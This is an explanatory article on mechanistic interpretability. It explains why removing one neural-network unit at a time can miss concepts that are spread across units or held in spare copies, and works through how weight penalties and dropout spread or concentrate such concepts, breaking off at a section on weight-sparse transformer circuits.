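# Concepts Spread Across Many Units in Neural Networks, and What Removing One Unit at a Time Can Detect

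## Units, concepts and what an ablation test measures

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part influences the next, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, researchers have to study the trained network to learn how it reaches its outputs. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. One of their oldest tools is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network to see what changes, and it closely parallels the study of brain lesions.

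Ablation is easiest to interpret when each unit has a single function that no other unit shares, but many networks do not work that way. A network can represent a concept, meaning a property of the input such as "the last word was *an*", in one unit or across many, and limits on the size or number of its weights influence which happens. If the concept is spread across many units, an auditor who switches off one unit at a time may see no change even though the network is using the concept.

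### Neurons, heads, the residual stream and directions

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one number, its activation. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from it, does a computation and adds the result back. Components called attention heads copy information between positions in the text. Others, called MLP or feed-forward blocks, work on one position at a time, and a transformer's neurons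 are the hidden units of these blocks. Because every result stays in the sum, a component can influence any later component. The five models in that study, all small by current standards, each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

"Unit" here means a part that an experimenter can switch off separately, either a neuron or an attention head. Engineers chose these parts when they designed the network, and what it learns in training need not line up with them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that dividing a network into neurons, heads or even whole layers is a poor way to find meaningful parts. Many concepts correspond better to a direction, a fixed weighted combination of units. If two neurons have activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, the reading along one possible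 direction is 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂. Activations of 3 and 4 give a reading of 5, which is not the activation of either neuron.

### Shared concepts, busy units and spare copies

Discussions of "spread-out" concepts often run together three different situations.

In a distributed encoding, several units carry a concept jointly. For example, suppose two neurons each output 0.5 after the word *an*, and a later layer adds the outputs. Removing one neuron halves the signal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel in the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding every individually selective one.

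Redundancy means that several units carry the same concept, so the network can lose some of them with little or no change in output. Here both neurons output 1 after *an*, and the later layer needs only one of them.

A polysemantic unit serves several concepts. For example, a neuron might be active both after *an* and in French text. Polysemanticity differs from distributed encoding and redundancy, which concern how many units a concept has. One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, along overlapping directions. Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Reading one concept then picks up some interference from the others, which does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two concepts along the directions (1, 1) and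 (1, −1) both use both neurons, but there are no more concepts than neurons and the directions do not overlap. Researchers still dispute how common superposition is in real models.

The three situations can occur together in one network, and ablation affects each differently. Removing one unit of a distributed encoding weakens the behaviour, removing a redundant unit may do nothing, and removing a polysemantic unit can damage behaviours the experimenter did not intend to affect.

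### What to write in place of a unit

A program cannot simply run with a hole in it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes the point that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation must write some number in its place. For a unit *A* with activation *A*(*x*) on the input *x*, three choices are standard:

- Zero ablation replaces *A*(*x*) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of *A* over a sample of inputs.
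- Resampling ablation replaces it with *A*(*x*′), the value that the unit takes on some other input *x*′.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes all three as total ablation, unlike methods that only add noise to the original value. An experimenter can also pick *x*′ deliberately, which is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with activations saved from "The Louvre is in". The language, grammar and kind of question stay the same, so any change in the output concerns the landmark.

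Replacing a unit's activation with zero is the simplest option but the hardest to justify, because zero has no special meaning for most units. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts it only for units whose normal resting value is zero. Replacing activations with their mean can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Mueller repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their mean is at its centre. Resampling the activation from another input avoids impossible values for a single unit, but it also brings in information from that input, which can disrupt the network.

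The choice of replacement value can reverse a finding about what a group of neurons stores. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons whose zero ablation hurt the answers most. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation had removed a steady signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held anything about Paris in particular.

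### Effects, necessity and sufficiency

Let *m* be a score for the behaviour of interest and *S* a set of units. The effect of removing *S* is the behaviour before minus the behaviour after:

Δ(*S*) = *m*(intact) − *m*(*S* removed)

An effect of zero means that the removal did not change the behaviour, and a negative effect means that it made the behaviour stronger. Yavuz measures the behaviour by the margin, which is the model's score for its answer minus its score for a given alternative. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, or 75% of the original margin.

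A margin compares only two possible answers. Many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to detect any change in the prediction. It compares the model's probabilities before (*p*) and after (*q*) the intervention by summing *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, and is zero when the probabilities stay the same. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an ablation changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.33 with natural logarithms. Li and Subramani measure accuracy instead. Since removing any large set of parts makes a model worse, they compare each set with a random one of the same size and make-up, and count only the damage beyond what the random set causes.

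A group of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives removal of the other units under test. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, set numerical thresholds for both. They count a group of neurons as necessary on a given text if zeroing it produces a KL divergence of at least 0.7. They count it as sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when they zero the other MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that matter on a large share of all texts. They also require that zeroing the group together with those other neurons produce a divergence of at least 0.7, because if zeroing all those neurons had little effect, any group would pass as sufficient, even an empty one.

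Whether a set of components is sufficient depends on what the experimenter removed and what replaced it. One test in *Through the Looking Glass* keeps only the components that the paper's method found and replaces everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros make the result look better because they also remove the components that push against the answer.

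### The audit and the inference it does not support

A single-unit ablation audit, as the term is used here, has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a score for it and a set of inputs.
2. Ablate one unit, record the effect, restore the unit and go on to the next, until every unit has had its turn.
3. Set a threshold and flag each unit whose effect exceeds it.
4. Draw conclusions from the list of flagged units.

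The name describes a procedure rather than an official standard, but sweeps of this kind are routine. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching components one at a time to explore a model, and many at once to confirm a hypothesis about it. The audit's conclusions come only from the exploratory step.

When an ablation test flags a unit, the behaviour depends on that unit for the inputs and replacement used. The concept may still be present even if the test flags no units, as an example with two units shows.

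Suppose units *A* and *B* both output 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the network outputs max(*A*, *B*). When the concept is present, the network outputs 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the effect is 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, an effect of 1. The audit therefore flags neither unit, even though the output depends completely on the concept. In the vocabulary above, neither unit is necessary, each is sufficient, and the pair is necessary.

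Lowering the threshold does not help, because each single effect is exactly zero. Changing the kind of ablation does not help either. If the concept occurs in half of all inputs, mean ablation sets *A* to 0.5, and max(0.5, 1) is still 1.

The result of an ablation test depends on the rule by which the network combines the units. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three such rules and name them after logic gates. The table applies each rule to the two units. In every case, the concept is present and ablation sets a unit's activation to zero.

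| Rule | Intact output | Effect of removing *A* | Effect of removing *B* | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(*A*, *B*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER: *A* + *B* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND: min(*A*, *B*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary network components can implement the OR rule. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *A* − *B*), which equals 1 if either unit is on and 0 if neither is. In a toy transformer with two attention heads wired this way, none of the three automated search methods tested identified both heads.

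Mueller retells a story that philosophers use to illustrate the problem. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, in which one cause prevents a backup from acting unless the first fails. In preemption, removing one cause at a time can reveal the active cause but not the backup.

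One remedy is to run the test in reverse, by taking an input without the concept, where the output is 0, and setting one unit to 1. Under the OR rule, inserting either *A* or *B* alone changes the output to 1, so insertion finds both units. Under the AND rule, insertion finds neither unit, while removal finds both. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two tests as symmetric, and Mueller advises using both.

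Mueller also raises the best objection to worrying about the OR case. As of 2024 nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and Mueller expected most overlapping causes to add up, with each making a measurable contribution. Shilov and colleagues have since described a group of neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 in which removing any one member does almost no damage. Even causes that add up can be missed. If twenty units each supply 5% of a behaviour and the auditor flags only effects above 10%, none of the units will be flagged, just as under the OR rule. Mueller notes that a threshold sorts graded effects into causes and non-causes, so small contributors are wrongly counted as non-causes.

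### Encoded or used

An empty list can also be correct about the behaviour even though the network encodes the concept. A network may encode a concept, meaning that an observer can recover it from the activations, without using it to produce the output under study. Researchers test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare encoding without use to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might read the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it.

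Experiments have found layers where a probe can decode a concept but changing the activations doesn't affect the output, and layers where the reverse is true. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies how a language model represents and uses its conversation partner's level of expertise, which it has to infer from the text. A probe recovers the expertise level best at layer 8, but intervening on it there has no effect on the output. Interventions begin to affect the output only near layer 36. The result covers one model and 28 base conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. A probe can read the count accurately from certain final-layer activations, although changing them no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations flips the answer even though probes recover little about the count.

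Ablation can test only whether a network uses a unit for the behaviour that the auditor chose at the first step. Removing a unit that registers French text may have no effect on an arithmetic test but a large effect on a translation test. Even a clear effect does not establish what the unit does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing immediately when researchers silence a certain brain region but recover their song after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) add, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that ablating a unit in any finished network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit, because the network was trained with the unit present.

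## A small network worked by hand: how limits on weights spread or concentrate a concept

Engineers usually train a network with some limit on its weights, either a penalty that grows with their size or a fixed cap. Without one, a network with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. Such limits also affect how many units carry a concept, and for a simple enough network, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate this effect exactly.

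Suppose that *n* hidden units all respond to the same concept. Each outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. An output unit, the readout, multiplies each activation *h*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results:

*y* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The output *y* must be 1 when the concept is present, so the weights must sum to 1. Setting unit *i* to zero then lowers the output by exactly *w*ᵢ, so a single-unit ablation measures that unit's weight. The audit's findings therefore depend on how the limit on the weights divides this total among the units.

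The table shows three possible divisions and, for each, the quantities that common limits on weights restrict. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Division of the total | Sum of squares | L2 norm | Largest weight | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit with weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 units with weight 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
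| 16 units with weight 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 | 16 |

### Limits on the readout weights

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the quantity that training minimizes. To find the cheapest division, write each weight as an equal share plus a deviation, *w*ᵢ = 1/*n* + *d*ᵢ. Since the weights sum to 1, the deviations sum to 0, and

Σ *w*ᵢ² = 1/*n* + Σ *d*ᵢ²

where Σ means the sum over all units. Any deviation raises the total, so at the minimum every weight equals 1/*n*. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, give the intuition: squaring penalizes large weights out of proportion, which leads to models that distribute weight evenly over many features. Economists use the same arithmetic when they combine forecasts. The method in *L2-Relaxation* (2020) looks for the smallest sum of squares among weights that sum to 1, with a further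 condition based on estimated covariances.

The units contribute equal shares only because they respond equally. If unit *i* outputs *a*ᵢ instead of 1, the condition becomes Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ = 1, and the weights with the smallest sum of squares are *w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ/Σ *a*ⱼ². Each unit then contributes in proportion to the square of its response. With one unit that outputs 2 and four that output 1, the strong unit supplies half of the output and the others an eighth each.

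A hard cap on the L2 norm sets a minimum number of units. With *k* units in use, the sum of squares is at least 1/*k*, so the norm is at least 1/√*k*, and a cap of *R* requires at least 1/*R*² units. A cap of 0.25 therefore requires at least 16 units, and the weights can differ only if there are more than 16. With 32 units, for example, one can have a weight of about 0.205 while the other 31 split the rest equally, so an audit could find one prominent unit and 31 with effects below 0.026.

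Capping each weight at *B* is a weaker limit than capping the norm at *B*. Together, *k* units can supply at most *kB*, so *k* must be at least 1/*B*. A cap of 0.25 on each weight requires four units, while the same cap on the norm requires 16. The weights need not be equal. For example, a cap of 0.3 also requires four units, which could have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

Real training can impose a cap of this kind even when no one sets one explicitly. AdamW, a common algorithm for training language models, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by an amount that depends on a setting called the weight-decay factor. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove that if AdamW converges when it uses all the training data at every step, it ends at a point that meets the standard conditions for an optimum under a cap on every weight. The cap is 1 divided by the weight-decay factor.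 A factor of 0.1 gives a cap of 10, which is too loose to matter in the example above, where a single weight of 1 is enough. The factor would have to exceed 1 before the cap forced two units to share the concept.

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. That sum cannot fall below 1, because the weights sum to 1, and it equals 1 for every division without negative weights. One unit with weight 1, sixteen with 0.0625, and a pair with 0.7 and 0.3 all receive the same penalty. Since the penalty does not favor any of these divisions, the outcome depends on something else, such as the weights at the start of training.

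Small changes can break the tie in either direction. One is to add a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, a combination called the elastic net. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that as the L2 part shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the L1 solution with the smallest L2 norm, which here is the equal division. *A Component Lasso* (2013) cites a related result for regression, that the elastic net gives identical predictors equal coefficients. A review of these methods, *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), states the general rule that strictly convex penalties, which include L2, have this grouping effect, while L1 does not.

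The other small change is to make the units' responses differ. If one unit outputs 1.1 and the rest output 1, the strongest unit can supply the whole output with a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Shifting any of the output to a weaker unit raises the L1 penalty, so the solution with the smallest penalty uses the strongest unit alone. Under an L2 penalty, two units with responses of 1.1 and 1 would supply about 55% and 45% of the output.

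Limiting the number of nonzero readout weights concentrates the concept in fewer units. If the limit is one, a single unit has weight 1, and an audit that removes one unit at a time will find it immediately. The limit can also conflict with a cap on the size of each weight. With at most *K* nonzero weights of at most *B* each, the readout can reach 1 only if *KB* is at least 1. If the cap is 0.25, four weights can reach 1 only if each equals 0.25, and three can reach at most 0.75.

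### Weight decay when both layers are trainable

The derivations above hold the units' input weights fixed. Training normally adjusts those weights too, which changes the result for the L2 penalty. When applied to all of a network's weights, this penalty is called weight decay, because in plain gradient descent it shrinks every weight a little at each step. Zhang and colleagues note that the L2 penalty and weight decay can differ under other training algorithms.

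Let neuron *i* read the concept through an input weight *u*ᵢ and pass it on through an output weight *v*ᵢ. With ReLU and a positive input weight, its contribution to the output is *c*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. Under the usual convention weight decay charges half the sum of squares, ½(*u*ᵢ² + *v*ᵢ²). Because (|*u*ᵢ| − |*v*ᵢ|)² cannot be negative,

½(*u*ᵢ² + *v*ᵢ²) ≥ |*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ| = |*c*ᵢ|

The two sides are equal when the input and output weights have the same size, √|*c*ᵢ|, so the smallest possible penalty for a contribution *c*ᵢ is |*c*ᵢ|. One neuron that supplies the whole output has both weights at 1 and a penalty of 1. Four neurons that supply 0.25 each have weights of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25 each, so their total penalty is also 1.

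Weight decay on both layers thus acts as an L1 penalty on the neurons' contributions, and no longer spreads the concept. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove the general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, state the balance condition for networks of any architecture: at a minimum of the penalized objective, each ReLU neuron's input and output weights have equal norms. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls the effect the secret sparsity of weight decay.

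The term "sparsity" is slightly too strong when neurons are identical, because every way of dividing the work among them has the same weight cost. Savarese and colleagues prove that for *N* training examples there is always an optimal network with at most *N* + 1 neurons, but other optimal networks can be larger. They also trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden neurons, to fit the same ten points. Both reached the lowest possible weight cost but computed different functions.

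In a real network, training can also rotate a neuron's input weights towards a concept, which concentrates the concept in one respect. Suppose the concept is a direction in the input. A neuron whose input weights point 60 degrees away from it responds half as strongly as an aligned neuron with input weights of the same norm, so the same contribution incurs twice the penalty. Minimizing the penalty therefore removes misaligned neurons. It also removes neurons whose contributions partly cancel. For example, contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 sum to 1 but incur a penalty of 2.

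*How does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a full training procedure. A small "teacher" network produces the data, and a larger "student" network learns from them while the weight decay falls in steps. As the error goes to zero, every student neuron either points in exactly the direction of some teacher neuron or vanishes. The theorem doesn't limit how many student neurons can line up with the same teacher neuron. The concept ends up on one direction but may be divided among many neurons, so removing one neuron at a time could still show only small effects.

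Experiments with small networks suggest that penalties concentrate function in practice. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) used a game-theoretic method to measure how much each neuron contributed to performance, and compared this with the average size of the neuron's weights. In an unpenalized network with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, the two were almost unrelated. With a penalty, especially L1, they were closely related at every network size. The paper proposes that every neuron contributes in a network of just sufficient size, whereas penalties drive small weights towards zero and isolate the essential neurons. The correlation is indirect evidence of concentration, since it does not measure how many neurons carry a given concept.

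### Longer paths

With more than two layers, weight decay can favour a single path outright. Take *k* separate paths from input to output, each with one weight in each of *L* layers. A path's contribution is the product of its *L* weights. For a given product *c*, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size, |*c*|^(1/*L*), so the cheapest cost of the path is

(*L*/2) |*c*|^(2/*L*)

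With two layers this is |*c*|, as before. With three or more, the exponent is below 1, so two half-sized contributions incur a larger total penalty than one full-sized contribution. The table gives the total penalty when *k* paths equally share an output of 1.

| Equal paths | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.38 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.78 | 8 |

Savarese and colleagues derive this formula for parallel subnetworks of any width, though they scale the penalty differently. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) arrives at the same exponent. For three or more layers, Savarese and colleagues prove that no optimal solution uses more paths than there are training examples. As the number of layers grows, the penalty approaches a count of the paths in use.

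The result holds only if the paths stay separate until the output, and in most networks they do not. Suppose that three layers begin with one shared weight *s*, which feeds *k* neurons with input weights *u*ᵢ and output weights *v*ᵢ. Each neuron contributes *su*ᵢ*v*ᵢ to the output. For a given *s*, the smallest total penalty on the weights for an output of 1 is *s*²/2 + 1/*s*. Its minimum is 1.5, at *s* = 1, however many neurons carry the concept, so depth alone does not concentrate a concept in one neuron.

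### One neuron for several outputs

When a network has several outputs, weight decay also leads to what Shenouda and colleagues call neuron sharing, in which one neuron contributes to several outputs, rather than several neurons sharing a concept.

Suppose two outputs must each receive the concept at strength 1. If each has its own neuron, with input weights of norm 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If one such neuron feeds both, its output weights are (1, 1), with an L2 norm of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Shenouda and colleagues prove that merging two neurons always lowers the penalized objective if the neurons feed entirely different outputs and their input weights are close enough. When two neurons feed the same outputs in the same proportions, merging them leaves the penalty unchanged, as in the single-output case.

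Sharing makes a concept easier for an auditor to find but harder to isolate, because removing the merged neuron changes both outputs. The neuron need not be polysemantic, since it can respond to a single concept that the network uses for both outputs.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step, so it amounts to random ablation during training. Each unit stays on with probability θ, and its activation is divided by θ to keep the average output the same. If *b*ᵢ is 1 when unit *i* is on and 0 otherwise, the output is Σ (*b*ᵢ/θ)*c*ᵢ. Its average is Σ *c*ᵢ. The variance of *b*ᵢ/θ is (1 − θ)/θ, and the units switch off independently, so the variance of the output is

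((1 − θ)/θ) Σ *c*ᵢ²

The expected squared error equals the ordinary squared error plus this variance. Dropout therefore adds a penalty on squared contributions, and the earlier algebra shows that equal shares minimize it. With θ = 0.5, if a single unit produces the whole output, the output jumps between 0 and 2 and has a variance of 1. Splitting the output equally among sixteen units reduces the variance to 0.0625.

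*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives the same term for linear networks with one hidden layer, which have no ReLU. A unit's contribution in these networks is the norm of its input weights times the norm of its output weights. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal prove that this product is the same for all hidden units at every global optimum. For autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input) with the same weights in both layers, this is also true at every local optimum, however rarely dropout removes a unit. They also trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. The variance of the units' contributions fell towards zero during training, and it fell faster when dropout was stronger.

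Weight decay penalizes Σ |*c*ᵢ|, which is the same however identical neurons divide the total contribution. Dropout adds a multiple of Σ *c*ᵢ², so the combined penalty is an elastic net on the contributions, and any amount of dropout makes equal shares the lowest-penalty split. Mianjy and colleagues find that dropout also reduces the number of independent directions in the network's overall input-output map. A network can thus use few directions while spreading each over all its units, which makes it hard to audit by looking only at units.

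The variance term leaves out the randomness that real dropout brings to each training step. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) separates this randomness from the added penalty. In its experiments, reducing the randomness by averaging over several random choices of units per step made language models perform worse. The derivation here covers only the penalty, so it does not show how the randomness affects the division of work among units.

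### Limits on how many inputs a unit can read

Limiting the number of nonzero weights in the readout concentrated the concept, but the same kind of limit on each unit's input weights can spread it. Suppose each unit can take at most 8 inputs, and the concept depends on 64. No first-layer unit can detect the concept alone, and covering all 64 inputs takes at least 64/8 = 8 units. A ninth unit in the next layer can combine their outputs. If each unit can take only 4 inputs, the network needs 16 units in the first layer, 4 in the second and 1 in the third. A later section covers language models trained with almost all weights set to zero, where both effects can occur.

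An audit of the eight first-layer units gives different results for different concepts. If the concept is "all 64 inputs are on", zeroing any one unit makes the network miss it. If the concept is "at least 32 inputs are on", each unit passes on a subtotal, and the result depends on the input. With 40 inputs on, five per unit, zeroing one unit leaves a count of 35 and doesn't change the answer, but zeroing two leaves 30 and does. With 32 inputs on, four per unit, zeroing any one unit changes the answer. An auditor who zeroes one unit at a time and tests only clear cases of this second concept would flag none of the eight. The ninth unit holds the complete concept, and an audit that includes that unit flags it in every case.

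### Shared load and spare capacity

Removing one of the 16 equal units that an L2 penalty or dropout produces lowers the output from 1 to 0.9375. If the network answers "yes" when the output is at least 0.5, the answer is still "yes" after eight removals, when the output is exactly 0.5. It changes only at the ninth, when the output falls to 0.4375. An audit that removes each unit on its own and records only the answer therefore flags none of the 16.

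This arrangement is a shared load, a form of distributed encoding in which the full output needs every unit. A network can instead have spare capacity, which is a form of redundancy. Suppose each of the 16 units supplies 0.125, for a total of 2, and the network caps its output at 1. Eight units are then enough for the full output, so removing any eight does not change the output.

| Units removed | Output with shared load | Output with spare capacity |
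|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9375 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.4375 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

More precise measurement helps only when the load is shared. In that case each of the 16 units has an effect of 6.25%, so an auditor who measures the output itself and flags effects above 5% will flag them all. With spare capacity each single effect is zero, as under the OR rule, so no threshold can detect it. Methods that estimate effects from gradients fail on the capped output for a related reason, explained in the section on search methods. The reverse test, insertion, works in both cases, because switching on one unit raises the output from 0 to 0.0625 with a shared load and to 0.125 with spare capacity.

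If the concept again occurs in half of all inputs, mean ablation halves the effect of removing one of the 16 units that share the concept, to about 0.031. Mean ablation of all 16 units leaves the output at 0.5 on every input, so the network always answers "yes". Even then, an auditor who tests only inputs that contain the concept would see no change in the answer.

None of the weight penalties in this section would produce spare capacity. Once the output has reached its cap, additional weight increases the penalty without raising the output, so minimizing the penalty reduces the total from 2 to 1. Dropout can produce spare capacity. Suppose it keeps each unit on with probability 0.5 and doubles the activations of the units that remain. With the shared load, the capped output reaches 1 only if at least 8 of the 16 units stay on, so it falls short about 40% of the time. With spare capacity,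 4 units are enough, and the output falls short about 1% of the time.

Whether a network has spare capacity also depends on how accurate its output has to be. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) points out that a network with the minimum number of neurons for a given accuracy cannot lose any of them. A network that is more accurate than necessary can lose some and still meet the requirement. The 16 units that share the load can lose none if the output must be exactly 1, but they can lose eight if it only has to reach 0.5.

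Large trained networks seem to have both. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) examined the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers. Random groups of neurons in that layer, if large enough, carried nearly all the information of the full layer and differed from one another only by small, independent noise. The paper calls such groups clones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) puts their size at about 50 neurons for a data set of handwritten digits, 100 for photographs in 10 classes and 200 for photographs in 100 classes. With only that many random neurons, accuracy on the training images stayed almost at 100%. The remaining neurons are spare for those images but can still be useful for new ones, because combining more clones averages out more of their noise. An auditor testing the same neurons would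 therefore get different results on training data and new data. Clones appeared only in networks that were wide enough and trained to their best performance.

### Assumptions behind the results

The minimum numbers of units, 1/*R*² and 1/*B*, hold for any training method, but they assume that each unit outputs at most 1. The caps on weights therefore force a concept to spread only if something also limits the activations. If the earlier layer can amplify the signal so that one unit outputs 4, that unit needs a readout weight of only 0.25. It then satisfies a norm cap of 0.25 by itself, whereas units that output at most 1 would need to number at least 16.

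A cap on every weight in both layers can force the concept to spread across neurons. If the concept enters as a single input of 1 and no weight may exceed *B*, each neuron contributes at most *B*², so the network needs at least 1/*B*² neurons. For *B* = 0.25, that is 16 instead of 4. A cap on the combined L2 norm of both layers does not force any spreading. If the cap is at least √2, any division of the concept among neurons can satisfy it, provided no neuron's contribution is negative. No number of neurons can satisfy a lower cap.

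Fixing the output at exactly 1 is a simplification too. Real training minimizes the error and the penalty together, so the output settles below 1. If the objective is (1 − *y*)² + λ Σ *w*ᵢ², the best output from *n* equal weights is *n*/(*n* + λ). For λ = 1 that is 0.5 with one unit and about 0.94 with sixteen, so spreading the concept also makes the output more accurate. With an L1 penalty λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|, the best output is 1 − λ/2 however many units share the concept. It reaches 0 at λ = 2, where the concept no longer affects the output.

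The results for weight decay on both layers rely on an activation function whose output scales with its input, so that doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. ReLU and linear units have this property, but sigmoid units do not, because their output stays between fixed bounds. Savarese and colleagues point out that the trade between layers, and therefore the L1 result, is specific to activation functions that scale this way.

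Most of these derivations identify the network with the lowest penalty, but training may end at a different one. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* lists the learning rate, the starting weights and the distribution of the data as other influences on how weights develop. When several networks tie for the lowest penalty, these influences decide which neurons carry the concept, so two training runs with the same data and the same penalty can give an auditor different lists of neurons.

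## Language models trained with almost all weights set to zero

In the small network, limiting the number of nonzero weights could either concentrate a concept or spread it, and we can't tell from algebra alone which effect is stronger in a language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models under such a limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

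They expected the limit to concentrate concepts, because if a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, spreading a concept over extra neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. They measured the size of the circuit, the part of the network that is enough to perform a given task. They did not count how many units carry each concept, so their expectation rests on argument rather than measurement.

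### Keeping the weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on Python code. At each training step, after AdamW updates the weights, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, which starts at 100% and falls to the target over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives updates, and it becomes nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to keep. Each neuron also keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons permanently stop activating.

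### Nodes, edges and pruning

A node in these circuits is smaller than an attention head. It can be a neuron, one channel of a head's internal signals, or one channel that a component reads from or writes to in the residual stream. A channel is one position in a list of numbers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

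Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. To find the circuit for a task, they hold the model's weights fixed and train an on-off switch for every node. The training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. When a node is off, its activation is replaced with its mean over the training data. They then look for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

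This search, called pruning, tests whether a group of units is sufficient for a behaviour. It favours small groups, so it can miss spare copies. In the earlier example where either of two units is enough, pruning would keep one and discard the other. Removing the circuit from the intact network can reveal the missed copy, because that copy would still produce the behaviour. Gao and colleagues also ran this test, and performance on the tasks fell severely. Their circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, which is evidence against complete spare copies elsewhere in the network.

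### A circuit that closes strings

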